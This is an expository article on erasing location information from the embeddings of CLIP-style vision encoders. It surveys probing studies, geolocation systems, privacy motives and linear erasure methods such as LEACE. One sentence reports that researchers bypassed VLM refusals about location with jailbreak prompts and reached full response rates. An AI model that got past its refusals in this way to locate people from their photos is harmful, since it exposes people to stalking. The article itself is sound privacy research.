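# Erasing geographic information from vision encoder representations

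## What does it mean to erase geography from an image encoder?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that other programs can use. Image search compares embeddings to find similar pictures, classifiers use them to sort images into categories, and chatbots that accept photos rely on them for information about a picture. The embeddings from many widely used encoders also contain a fair amount of information about where a photo was taken, although nobody designed them to. Erasing geography means changing the embeddings, or the network that produces them, to remove this information while keeping the rest usable.

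### How a CLIP-style encoder works

The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (they used 32,768) and produces a vector for every image and every text. The program then computes the cosine similarity of each image with each text, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This gives an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. Training adjusts both networks to raise the N similarities on the diagonal and lower the other N² − N. The image network is trained only to produce vectors that help match images to their captions within the batch. MetaCLIP and SigLIP vary the data or the loss function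 but also learn by matching images with text, and "CLIP-style encoder" covers all three.

Most current encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and carry one vector per patch, called a patch token, through their layers. CLIP adds another vector, the summary token, which collects information from the whole image, and it matches only this token with captions.

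A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that receives the output of a vision encoder and answers in text. Some authors, including Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, also count CLIP itself as a VLM. Radford and colleagues built a small VLM for comparison by converting the image network's output into four tokens and putting these before the text as a prefix. Later VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5 usually pass the patch tokens, several hundred per image, to the language model, so editing only the summary token would not change the language model's input. LLaVA-1.5's developers also started from a frozen CLIP encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they trained the connection to the language model, so any geographic information in CLIP's patch tokens is also available to the VLM.

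### Where the geography comes from

Suppose a batch contains two photos of beaches, one with the caption "beach near Salvador, Brazil" and the other "beach huts in Cornwall". An image vector that records only "beach" is not enough to match each photo to its caption. Vegetation, building style and the colour of the light help distinguish the two places, so a vector that records them gives a lower loss. Over millions of batches, the embedding comes to include such cues and the place names associated with them.

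Place names are common enough in captions for this to matter. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions containing one of 20 everyday words (such as house, car or beach) from three large datasets and had a language model pick out the locations. Between 42% and 45% of the captions gave a location. The rate varied widely by subject. In Re-LAION2B-en, the English part of a widely used web dataset, 15% of living-room captions gave a location, compared with 83% of hotel captions. These figures aren't estimates for captions in general, because the sample covers only those 20 words, or for CLIP's own training data. However, Radford and colleagues searched for CLIP's data with a list of 500,000 queries that included the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, so the list must include many cities and landmarks.

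The places named in captions are unevenly distributed. In Basu and colleagues' data, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48% of the samples with a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. An encoder trained on such captions has presumably had far more training examples for distinguishing Florida from Maine than Chad from Niger.

CLIP learns something like country detectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) broke CLIP's patch vectors down into thousands of separate features and looked at the images that activate each one. One feature responded to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They found nothing comparable in DINOv2, an encoder trained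 on images without captions. They inspected the features by hand and could have missed a counterpart in DINOv2, so its apparent absence is weaker evidence than the Brazil feature. Erasing a feature like this may also remove cultural information, because a flag and a pavement pattern are as much about culture as location.

### Reading location out of an embedding

A linear probe is the usual way to check whether embeddings contain a property. To probe for location, we could run 2,000 photos with known coordinates through the frozen encoder. We would use half of the photos to fit one weight for each number in the embedding, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the photo's latitude, and fit a second set of weights for longitude. We would then test how well the weights predict the coordinates of the other half.

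The score is R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that the probe predicts. It compares the probe with a baseline that always guesses the average, such as the average latitude. If the baseline's squared error averages 400 (typically 20 degrees off) and the probe's averages 100 (10 degrees off), then R² = 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that only matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse than the baseline on new photos scores below 0. Locatelli and colleagues used this kind of probe, with a penalty on large weights, and the larger caption-trained models they probed averaged above 0.4.

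A good score shows that a linear model can predict location from the embedding, but not that the encoder, or anything built on it, uses location for its ordinary work. A linear model only adds up weighted numbers, so a more flexible model may still find location in the embedding when the linear model scores 0.

It is also not entirely clear what a successful probe has detected. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted coordinates from embeddings of satellite images but did not claim that the embeddings encode coordinates as such, because the predictor might have been recognising countries or quirks of the dataset. The difference doesn't matter to a stalker trying to locate someone, but it determines what an erasure method has to remove.

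### Who wants it gone, and who does not

Privacy is the most obvious reason to erase geography from an image encoder. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models to locate 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world using visible clues, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location away. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of them within 1 km of the true spot, at about 17 cents per photo. As an example of the harm such exposure can cause, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, cite a man who worked out where a Japanese idol lived from selfies she had posted, and assaulted her.

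Neither of these shows how much of the leak depends on geographic information in the encoder. A VLM that can read a Portuguese shop sign can infer that the photo is from Brazil or Portugal even if its encoder represents neither country, as long as the encoder still passes on the letters.

The other reason to erase geography, which involves no bad actor, is that a classifier built on embeddings may rely on the region and then fail elsewhere. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that CLIP with a small trained adapter identified animals with 84.77% accuracy in African camera-trap photos but only 16.17% in American ones. The paper attributes part of the drop to background, lighting and environment, so removing the region from the embedding might leave the classifier little to go on except the animal. But the species also differ between the continents, and *WildIng*'s remedy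 is to add text descriptions of the animals, not to remove anything. Its results therefore show that there is a problem, but not whether erasure would solve it.

Some researchers pursue the same aim by adding geographic information instead of removing it. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) gives the classifier the photo's coordinates along with the image. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) tests whether it helps to add a country's name to the text that CLIP compares with the image. Their reasoning is that objects such as tools look different in different parts of the world, so information about the country should help a classifier recognize them. It is therefore not clear that removing geographic information is better, even when the goal is robustness.

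Some people need the location itself. Locatelli and colleagues name environmental monitoring, urban planning and disaster response as examples. Zhang and colleagues mention climate mapping, but allow that geography may get in the way of a worldwide search for similar-looking sites. An emergency team with unlabelled flood photos needs to know where they were taken, which is also what a stalker wants to know about a photo, so no single setting of the encoder will suit everybody.

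### Four places to intervene

Four different measures go under the name of protecting location, and they act at different points between the camera and the answer.

A user can edit a photo before sharing it. GeoShift, a tool built by Shi and colleagues, changes a few small, revealing details so that the picture points to a plausible wrong place. This cut the share of photos that Gemini-3-Flash located within 1 km from 25.71% to 3.81%. *GeoShield* (2025) adds faint noise to the image for the same purpose. These edits leave the encoder unchanged and protect only the edited photos. To undo the protection, an attacker needs the original photo or a way to work out the location despite the changes. Having the model's weights, rather than access through an API (a provider's interface for outside users), makes little difference to this. Attackers who asked for several candidate places or discarded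 conflicting clues regained some accuracy against GeoShift.

An operator can instead edit the embedding. After the ordinary encoder processes the photo, a fixed transformation removes location from the vector before any other program receives it. This is called concept erasure, and LEACE is the best-known linear method. An API user who receives only edited vectors cannot skip the transformation, but can still train a stronger probe on them to try to recover location. Anyone who has the encoder's weights can remove the transformation and get the original embeddings.

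Unlearning changes the encoder's weights, so there is no separate erasure step that someone could remove. *CLIPErase* (2024) did this for objects. When an image generator used the altered CLIP text encoder, the share of its pictures with a detectable apple fell from 100% to 2%. After unlearning, someone who holds the weights has to train the encoder further to restore the ability, and an API user can attempt that only if the provider offers fine-tuning that updates the encoder. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used a method between unlearning and embedding edits, suppressing chosen features inside CLIP while it ran. They tried it on faces, birds and misleading text in images. Anyone running the model could switch the suppression off.

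The last measure is to train the final model to refuse questions about location. This changes only the model's answers and leaves the encoder and its embeddings as they were. Wang and colleagues got around such refusals with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to bypass a model's safeguards, and raised the response rate up to 100%. An ordinary API user can do the same because the method requires only text input.

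Only embedding edits and weight changes erase anything from an encoder's output. Their privacy benefit is limited because OpenAI published CLIP's weights in 2021, so an attacker who has the photo can use an unedited encoder. *GeoCLIP* (2023), a model built for locating photos, runs on those public weights. Erasure protects people when the attacker has the embeddings but not the photo, as with a shared database of vectors, or when the attacker's only capable model is one whose provider did the erasing. This limit doesn't weaken the case for using erasure to build classifiers that don't depend on region, since nobody there is trying to undo the removal.

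### Three tests of a removal

A successful removal has to make location unreadable, leave other abilities alone, and hold up under further training.

Geography is unreadable when a probe trained on the altered embeddings scores an R² of about 0 on new photos, and a careful evaluator will try non-linear probes too. New photos are essential because a method can suppress the particular examples it has seen and leave the concept in place. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-tested unlearning methods for multimodal language models and found substantial gaps between examples used in the unlearning and examples kept out of it. *LACUNA* (2026), which deals with text models, similarly requires unlearning to carry over to paraphrases. Keeping training and test examples separate is harder with geography, because two photos from one street are nearly the same example.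 Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped sites within 25 km of each other and never split a group between training and test.

To test whether the encoder keeps its other abilities, one compares its performance before and after erasure on tasks unrelated to place and on tasks close to it, such as recognising flags or reading foreign scripts. Losses on either kind of task are collateral damage. *PRMU* (2026), a benchmark for removing knowledge about particular people, similarly scores locality and general utility separately from forgetting.

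Further training can help test whether erasure removed geographic information. If the encoder learns to predict location again, that alone is weak evidence that the information remained, because enough labelled photos can teach geography to an encoder that never had any. A fair test therefore compares the erased encoder with one that never learned geography. If the erased encoder needs only a small fraction of the photos or training steps that the other needs, the erasure mostly hid the information instead of removing it.

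There is little direct evidence on geography for any of the three. A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that erases location from a general-purpose photo encoder, so none measures the damage or the recovery afterwards. There are good measurements of how readable location is before removal. The closest recent audit is the satellite work by Zhang and colleagues, who located 284 European solar farms from one set of embeddings with a mean error of 168 to 193 km, depending on the predictor, compared with 1,350 km for random guessing. They erased nothing, and 81% of the farms were in Spain.

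Locatelli and colleagues provide a hint about collateral damage, though they replaced geographic information rather than removing it. Inside one VLM, they took the vector for a photo of the Step Pyramid of Djoser and overwrote the half of its dimensions most useful for predicting location with values from a photo of the Trevi Fountain. The model then placed the pyramid in Rome, but its longer answers sometimes became repetitive or mixed up the two places. No one has measured relearning for geography. The existing results cover other concepts and other kinds of model.

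## How strongly do CLIP-style encoders encode location?

Judging an erasure method requires knowing how much location information the encoder's embeddings contained before removal. For the larger CLIP-style encoders, this depends mostly on what the photo shows. Locatelli and colleagues could predict more than 70% of the variance in latitude and longitude from CLIP's embeddings of street scenes and landmarks, but only 16% from those of everyday objects. Even for street scenes and landmarks, the predictions were typically off by around a thousand kilometres.

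### Early tests with countries and regions

Radford and colleagues included a geolocation test when they introduced CLIP in 2021. *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller study, based on 6,296 Wikimedia Commons images taken in 30 countries between 1826 and 2021. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings to predict the region. The classifier was right for 93.3% of test images with the best CLIP model and 54.1% with ResNet-50, an older image network trained without captions. Guessing in proportion to how common each region is would be right about 12.5% of the time.

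CLIP can also match images to written descriptions without further training. When the researchers compared each image with one sentence per country, the best CLIP model picked the right country 72.9% of the time. Twelve volunteers, each looking at 60 of the images, averaged 48.3%.

These scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary photos, because the researchers hand-picked images with recognisable clues such as architecture, clothing and writing. When they traced which parts of an image matched the name of its location, they often found clothing or text, such as the Chinese characters on a board.

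Network design alone doesn't account for CLIP's advantage, since a CLIP model with the same design as ResNet-50 reached 72.1%. Training on images with text evidently doesn't guarantee a good representation of location, because ViLT, which was also trained this way, scored between 42.7% and 45.1%, below ResNet-50. The researchers attribute ViLT's low scores to the simple way it turns image patches into vectors.

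### Probing for coordinates

Choosing among eight regions is a coarse test. Locatelli and colleagues instead tried to predict coordinates for a much wider range of photos. They started with 4.2 million Flickr photos with known locations and sorted them by visual content into 40 groups, such as streets, food, musicians and flowers. They also took one photo for each of 15,453 landmarks from Google Landmarks.

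Both collections contain far more photos from some parts of the world than from others. The G7 countries account for 57% of the Flickr photos and Africa for 1.6%, while Europe accounts for 67% of the landmark photos. To reduce this imbalance, the researchers divided the globe into cells along administrative boundaries and drew 5,000 photos for each Flickr group, and 5,000 landmarks, with at most five from any cell. This helped somewhat in the Flickr sample, where the G7 share fell to 44% and the African share rose to 3.7%, but Europe's share of the landmark sample stayed about the same.

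The probe was a ridge regression, which finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A has one row per photo and one column per number in the embedding, and Y holds the latitudes and longitudes. The first term is the squared error in degrees. The second is the penalty on large weights, which matters when there are hundreds of them and only a few thousand photos, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. The researchers fitted such a probe at every layer of every model, using the summary token where there was one and the last token in the VLMs. They split each set of photos into five parts and tested on each part in turn.

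The table gives R² for two sizes of CLIP and for two large vision-only encoders, meaning encoders that learned from images without captions.

| Photos | CLIP-base | CLIP-large | DINOv2-giant | Web-SSL DINO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Landmarks | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Sports | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| People in close-up | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
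| Food | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Flowers | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Objects | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Average over all groups | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Given only an image, LLaVA-1.5 had the highest score of any model, 0.80 on streets. LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP encoder, and the location signal weakened as the image passed into its language model, so this score is probably in large part another measurement of CLIP.

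R² can make a probe seem more precise than it is, because it compares squared errors. At an R² of 0.72, the typical error is √(1 − 0.72), or about 53%, of the error from always guessing the average. For photos of objects, where R² is 0.16, it is about 92%, so the probe hardly improves on guessing the average.

Photos of sport and close-ups of people fall in the middle of the table. Sport photos reveal a good deal about location, perhaps because some sports are popular only in certain countries, and even the close-ups reveal some. The probe may be using clothes, faces or the background, and Locatelli and colleagues did not separate their effects. If it relies on people's appearance, removing location from the embedding could also remove information about people.

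The models in the columns differ in more than whether they were trained on captions. Locatelli and colleagues point out that the small CLIP-base beats the much larger DINOv2-giant on average, but the margin is narrow (0.278 against 0.262), and DINOv2-giant is clearly ahead on streets. The advantage of the caption-trained models is much clearer for CLIP-large. It is also large for photos with prominent text, where CLIP-large scores 0.41 and DINOv2-giant 0.15. This may be because CLIP's training rewards reading words in an image when the same words are likely to appear in the caption.

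In the VLMs, probe results also depended on whether the prompt included a question about location. With only an image as input, R² fell through the later layers of Gemma 3, Google's open VLM, in some cases to below zero. It fell much less when the researchers added a request to guess the coordinates. With this request, Qwen2.5-VL, a comparable model from Alibaba, reached 0.88 on landmarks, while adding random tokens brought no significant gain. A probe score near zero at one point inside a VLM is therefore poor evidence that location information is gone. The information may still be in other tokens, and a question about location can bring it back to the token that the probe reads, so a test of erasure in a VLM has to include such questions.

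### Do captions make the difference?

CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different images, so the gap between them could come from the images rather than the captions. To control for this, Locatelli and colleagues compared encoders that were all trained on MetaCLIP, a dataset of captioned images from the web. The MetaCLIP encoders used both the images and the captions, while Web-SSL DINO and the masked autoencoders used only the images. Web-SSL DINO learned to give matching vectors to altered versions of the same image, and the masked autoencoders learned to fill in hidden patches. The scores are for landmarks.

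| Encoder | Parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-base | 87 million | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP-large | 300 million | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | 600 million | 0.73 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 300 million | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 1 billion | 0.39 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 7 billion | 0.56 |
| Masked autoencoder | 300 million | 0.11 |
| Masked autoencoder | 1 billion | 0.14 |

At 300 million parameters, MetaCLIP-large, which was trained with captions, scores 0.70 and the DINO encoder scores 0.26. This is the fairest comparison in the table, but MetaCLIP-large trained for more than six times as long (12.8 billion steps against 2 billion, presumably counted in images). A shortage of computation can't explain the whole gap, because the largest DINO encoder scores only 0.56 with 7 billion parameters and 8 billion training steps. Multiplying parameters by steps gives a rough measure of computation, and by that measure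 it used about 15 times as much as MetaCLIP-large.

The images are the same and computation doesn't explain the result, but MetaCLIP had both captions and a different training objective, so this comparison can't separate their effects. DINO's objective rewards the encoder for giving altered versions of an image the same vector, which may teach it to ignore some of what the alterations change. If they change the colours, for example, the encoder may learn to record less about the light, which is one of the clues to location. So some of DINO's low score could come from its objective rather than from the lack of captions.

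A cleaner experiment would train the same CLIP-style encoder twice on the same images, once with the original captions and once with every place name removed. Locatelli and colleagues could not do this because they studied only existing models. If the second encoder scored much lower at predicting location, place names would be the main source of the location information, and removing them from captions would be a way to avoid learning it. If it scored nearly as high, ordinary words such as "sari" or "tuk-tuk" would be enough to teach location, and removing place names would do little to prevent it.

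The table shows that encoders can learn to encode location without captions. Training on images alone gives an R² of 0.56, higher than the smallest MetaCLIP's, and DINO's scores rise with model size. An operator who replaced CLIP with a vision-only encoder to protect privacy would reduce the location signal but not remove it.

### Could the encoders simply remember the captions?

The Flickr photos had been public for years before any of these models existed, so some of them may have been in the training data with their captions. If so, an encoder might score well by memorising particular photos rather than learning about places in general.

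To check, Locatelli and colleagues searched the captions of their 200,000 Flickr photos. They removed 17 photos whose captions contained coordinates and 17,634 whose captions named a country, then refitted the probes. No score fell by more than 0.025, and the scores for streets went up.

This rules out the possibility that the encoders stored captions that named the country. They could still have stored captions that gave the location in other ways, because the filter looked only for countries and coordinates and would miss a caption such as "Sunday morning in Salvador". The landmark dataset has no captions, but most of its photos come from Wikimedia Commons, where files usually have descriptive names, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have seen such famous scenes in training.

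Memorisation would matter in designing an erasure method, because a method fitted to photos of famous landmarks might remove the landmarks' identities but leave more general clues to location in place. It might then fail to erase the location from a photo of an ordinary street.

### From R² to kilometres

Locatelli and colleagues also converted the probes' errors for landmarks into distances. The median error for CLIP-large was 1,092 km overall, but it varied by continent: 828 km in Europe, 1,950 km in Asia, 2,001 km in North America, 2,441 km in Africa, 5,258 km in Oceania and 8,152 km in South America. The best of the five models they compared this way, a version of Gemma 3, had a median error of 963 km.

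These distances are small enough to tell southern Europe from Scandinavia but too large to find a particular street or house, even with the probe that explains 72% of the variance.

Distance and R² don't always rank the models in the same order either. One version of Qwen2.5-VL had a higher R² on landmarks than CLIP-large (0.75 against 0.72) but a larger median error (1,174 km). R² squares the errors, so a few very large misses can lower it a lot, but the size of those misses doesn't affect the median. R² also counts a degree of longitude the same everywhere, although it covers 111 km at the equator and only about half that at the latitude of Oslo. Locatelli and colleagues chose squared error in degrees because it makes the probes easy to fit, and acknowledge that distance along the Earth's surface is a better measure. A study of erasure would benefit from reporting both R² and distance.

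The South American error of 8,152 km is greater than the length of the continent, so for at least half of the landmarks there, the prediction was outside South America. Locatelli and colleagues nevertheless write that the models generally stay within the correct part of the world, except in Oceania. They rely partly on another measure, the share of candidate places that are closer to the true location than the prediction is. For CLIP-large in South America, this share was only 5.4%. But South America has 2.5% of the photos in the landmark collection, and the sampling hardly changed the balance between continents. A share of 5.4% is therefore about twice as many places as the whole continent has in the data, and it is low mostly because there are few candidates nearby.

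It is also unclear how much of the error comes from the encoder. If South America has the same share of the sample, the probe had only about 100 South American landmarks to learn from. The penalty on large weights also pulls its predictions towards the average of the training photos, most of which are European. CLIP's embeddings may contain a good deal about South America that this probe did not learn to use. After an erasure, a probe with the same weakness would fail on South American photos whether or not the erasure had worked there. To tell whether it had, an evaluator would need many more photos from the south and a separate score for each continent.

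### What larger readouts recover

Locatelli and colleagues repeated the experiment using small neural networks with one hidden layer, to check whether the vision-only encoders represented location in a non-linear way that the linear probe had missed. No model's score rose significantly.

The linear probe may still have missed some location information. Each probe, linear or not, learned from about 4,000 photos, which is very few for recognising places worldwide. Geolocation systems that use the same frozen encoder with far more training data do much better.

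*GeoCLIP* leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds two trainable linear layers. A second network turns coordinates into vectors, and training on 4.7 million Flickr photos brings each photo's vector close to the vector for its coordinates. To locate a new photo, the program compares it with 100,000 candidate coordinates and picks the closest match. On Im2GPS3k, a standard set of test photos, GeoCLIP placed 14.1% of photos within 1 km of their true location and 50.7% within 200 km. Its median error was therefore just under 200 km, compared with 1,092 km for the small probe, although the two were tested on different photos.

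*GeoMetric* (Cui, Shi et al., 2026) also trained small networks on top of a frozen CLIP, but compared each new photo with a gallery of 4.1 million photos whose locations were known. Using the location of the nearest match as the prediction, without a language model, gave a median error of 185.5 km on the same test set and placed 14.0% of the photos within 1 km of their true location.

For some photos, CLIP's frozen embeddings contain enough information to find the street, if the attacker has a few million labelled photos to compare them with. The conclusion that CLIP encodes the region but not the street therefore applies only to the small probe.

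How often this works depends a lot on the photos. *GeoCLIP* also reports results for street views spread evenly over the world, where only 0.6% of predictions came within 1 km and fewer than half within 750 km, so the median error was closer to that of the small probe. The likely reason is that Flickr photos show places that many people photograph. A photo of the Trevi Fountain has an embedding similar to those of other photos of the fountain. A search among labelled photos therefore finds its location without any general knowledge of Italy, but there is no such match for a country road in Kazakhstan.

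This way of finding the location is hard to block with erasure. Two photos of the same fountain can still have similar embeddings after everything that linearly predicts latitude and longitude is removed, and image search relies on that same similarity.

The amount of training data matters more for pinpointing a photo's location than for identifying the broad area. *GeoCLIP* reports that training on only 5% of its photos, roughly 236,000, lowered the share located within 1 km from 14.1% to 10.8% but hardly changed the share within 2,500 km (83.8% to 83.2%). So a tester with a modest number of photos can measure the continental part of the signal fairly well, but will underestimate what someone with more data could find.

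Cui and colleagues also provide a little evidence on the role of place names. They trained their system with and without sentences naming each photo's city, state and country. Leaving the sentences out raised the median error from 185.5 to 235.2 km. This result concerns the networks on top of CLIP, not CLIP's own training, but unlike in the comparison between MetaCLIP and DINO, the photos were the same and only the text changed.

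*What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) compares how well frozen and adapted CLIP encoders tell regions apart, which is harder when neighbouring areas share vegetation, road systems and building styles.

### Do a few dimensions hold the location?

If location occupied a small, separate part of the embedding, one could erase it by setting that part to zero. A finding by Locatelli and colleagues seems to suggest that it does. They ranked the embedding's dimensions, the individual numbers in the vector, by the size of their weights in the probe, then fitted new probes using only the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. With about 40% of the dimensions, the new probes did nearly as well as with all of them. For the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the top 10% was enough to reach 90% of the best score.

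They conclude that the geographic information is concentrated in a small subset of the dimensions. The experiment shows that these dimensions are enough to predict location, but not that removing them would make location unreadable, because the remaining dimensions might also encode it.

If two dimensions of an embedding both record latitude exactly, a probe needs only the first to predict latitude perfectly. Deleting that dimension wouldn't reduce accuracy, because a new probe could use the second. CLIP could easily have similar redundancy. The embedding used for CLIP-large has 768 dimensions, so deleting the top 40% (about 307) would leave about 461 from which to predict location.

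Ridge regression can also distort the ranking, because it divides the weight between dimensions that carry the same signal. With two identical dimensions, it assigns weights of 0.5 and 0.5 rather than 1 and 0, since the predictions are the same and the penalty is smaller (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1). With ten copies, each would get a weight of only 0.1. A signal with many copies can therefore rank low, although it is the hardest kind to erase.

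Locatelli and colleagues don't report how well a probe does on the bottom 60% of the dimensions, or on a random 40%. If R² stayed high on the bottom 60%, deleting the top 40% would be pointless. If a random 40% did almost as well, the location signal would be spread throughout the embedding rather than concentrated. They did compare against a random selection when swapping dimensions between images, but those experiments measure what the model writes, not what a probe can still read.

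They also compared the weights that the probes learned for different kinds of photo, such as food and streets. The average correlation between two sets of weights was 0.55 for latitude and 0.59 for longitude in CLIP-large, and around 0.3 in the DINOv2 models. So CLIP-large represents location in a partly similar way whatever the photo shows, which helps a method that has to remove it with a single transformation. But a transformation fitted to street scenes would probably leave some location information in photos of food, so its designer should fit it on many kinds of photo and test it on each kind separately.

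The correlation rose above 0.7 for CLIP-large when the researchers kept only the 40% most important dimensions. Some of that increase is expected, because dropping the small weights also removes much of the noise.

### Testing on places the probe has not seen

All of these scores depend on how researchers split the photos into training and test sets. If neighbouring photos end up in both sets, the score overstates how well the probe would do in a new place. Locatelli and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting each cell to five photos, and using one photo per landmark also reduces it. But they describe no rule for keeping neighbouring photos in the same set, so a test photo could still have up to four training photos from its own cell. Their paper doesn't show how much this raised the scores.

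Zhang and colleagues were much more careful about this in their study of satellite embeddings. They used solar farms because these look much alike everywhere, so telling a forest from a city can't produce a good prediction. Their best results came from AlphaEarth, an embedding that condenses a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for each point on the ground.

A ridge regression on AlphaEarth located farms with a mean error of 180 km when neighbouring farms were kept on the same side of the train-test split. Random guessing, with an error of 1,350 km, is too weak a baseline because the guesses were spread over the whole range of latitudes and longitudes, while most of the farms were in Spain. Always guessing the middle of Spain would surely do much better.

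Two other comparisons are more informative. The researchers fitted the same regression to the raw satellite measurements at the centre of each farm, and its mean error was 392 km, so location is easier to predict from the embedding than from the colours in the image. They also shuffled the locations of whole groups of farms 999 times, refitting the regression each time. The shuffled versions kept the same uneven layout, with most of the farms in Spain, but none did as well as the real one. When each country counted equally, the error rose to 333 km for AlphaEarth and 815 km for the raw measurements. The overall error therefore depends heavily on Spain, but the embedding still predicts location better than the raw measurements do.

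The researchers then made the test harder by removing all training farms within a certain distance of any test farm, and increased that distance in steps from 25 to 100 km. The errors generally grew, by amounts that depended on the embedding and the type of predictor. They note that some of this increase may come from having fewer farms to train on. Nearby farms evidently helped, but the predictors still worked without them.

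The hardest test left a whole country out of the training data. Predictors trained without British farms located them with a mean error of 157 to 189 km, depending on the type of predictor. This would be very difficult if the embedding recorded only a farm's country, because the predictor would have had no examples of the British label. It is easier to explain if the embedding contains something that changes gradually across Europe, such as the effects of climate. Errors for Romania were far larger, between 884 and 1,515 km. Only two of the farms were there, and Romania is further east than any other country in the set, so the predictor had to extrapolate.

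Neural networks with up to eight hidden layers were sometimes better than linear regression and sometimes worse, which agrees with what Locatelli and colleagues found for photos. However, a large network was unlikely to do well with only 284 farms.

The solar farm results show that an embedding can reveal location even when the subject of the image hardly varies. They are weaker evidence about CLIP, because a year of satellite images captures seasonal changes that a single photo can't. CLIP's score of 0.16 for photos of objects suggests that its embeddings contain much less location information when a photo shows little of the surroundings.

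Nobody seems to have run the country test on CLIP. A probe could be trained on photos from every country except Brazil and then used to locate photos from Brazil. If it placed them near Brazil, CLIP's embeddings would contain a gradual location signal that extends to places outside the probe's training data, and an erasure method would have to remove that signal. If it failed, the probes that score above 0.7 on streets would mostly be recognising countries and cities from their training data, and an erasure method might only need to make those places indistinguishable from one another.

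## How does linear erasure work, and what should count as location?

The labels given to a linear eraser determine what it removes. If the labels are coordinates, it removes the parts of an embedding that rise or fall steadily with latitude and longitude. If they are country names, it removes the differences between countries' average embeddings. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a formula that does either with the smallest possible change to the embedding. Researchers still have to choose the labels, which is the harder decision for geography.

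### An embedding with two numbers

Suppose an embedding contains only two numbers, x₁ for the signage in a photo and x₂ for the vegetation. Both numbers, and the photo's longitude z, are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of two standardised quantities is the average of their product. It is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they are always equal. Suppose signage has a covariance of 0.5 with vegetation and 0.8 with longitude, and vegetation has a covariance of 0.4 with longitude.

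The best linear probe for longitude predicts 0.8x₁. It gives vegetation no weight because vegetation's covariance with signage fully accounts for its covariance with longitude (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). The probe's R² is 0.8² = 0.64.

Setting signage to zero doesn't erase longitude, even though the original probe uses only signage. A new probe can use vegetation instead and reach an R² of 0.4² = 0.16. The same redundancy makes deleting an embedding's highest-ranked dimensions unreliable.

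### The methods before LEACE

Linear erasure was first used to remove gender from word embeddings. As Kim, Jung and Kim (2026) recount in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?*, a 2016 method found the directions that encoded gender and subtracted them, but later researchers showed that the words still clustered by gender.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in 2020, repeats the subtraction until no linear classifier can predict the concept. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the directions that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains (described in Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*).

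INLP, applied to the two-number embedding with a regression probe instead of the classifier, would remove signage in the first round and vegetation in the second. Nothing would be left, even though most of the variation in vegetation has no linear relation to longitude.

INLP can remove far more dimensions than necessary. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) tried to remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the embeddings of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE needed to remove only 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

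Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), from 2022, uses a single projection instead of a series. It trains the projection to hide the concept from a linear classifier while training the classifier to detect it. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's embeddings, RLACE came close to perfect erasure while changing the embeddings only slightly, but it took roughly 100 times as long as LEACE. LEACE calculates its projection directly from averages and covariances, so it needs no training.

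### Why the covariance has to be zero

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the numbers in the embedding, and c the vector of their covariances with the label. The best least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹c, and for a standardised label its R² is cᵀΣ⁻¹c. This R² is 0 when c is zero, because every weight is then 0 and the probe predicts the average label for every photo, and it is positive otherwise. Stopping this kind of probe from predicting location therefore means making c zero. The same is true for the ridge probes that Locatelli and colleagues used, since their penalty only pulls the weights closer to 0.

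Country labels need one column per country, with a 1 for each photo taken there and a 0 for every other photo. The covariance between a number in the embedding and the column for Brazil equals the share of photos from Brazil multiplied by the gap between that number's average for Brazil and its overall average. All the covariances are therefore 0 exactly when every country has the same average embedding.

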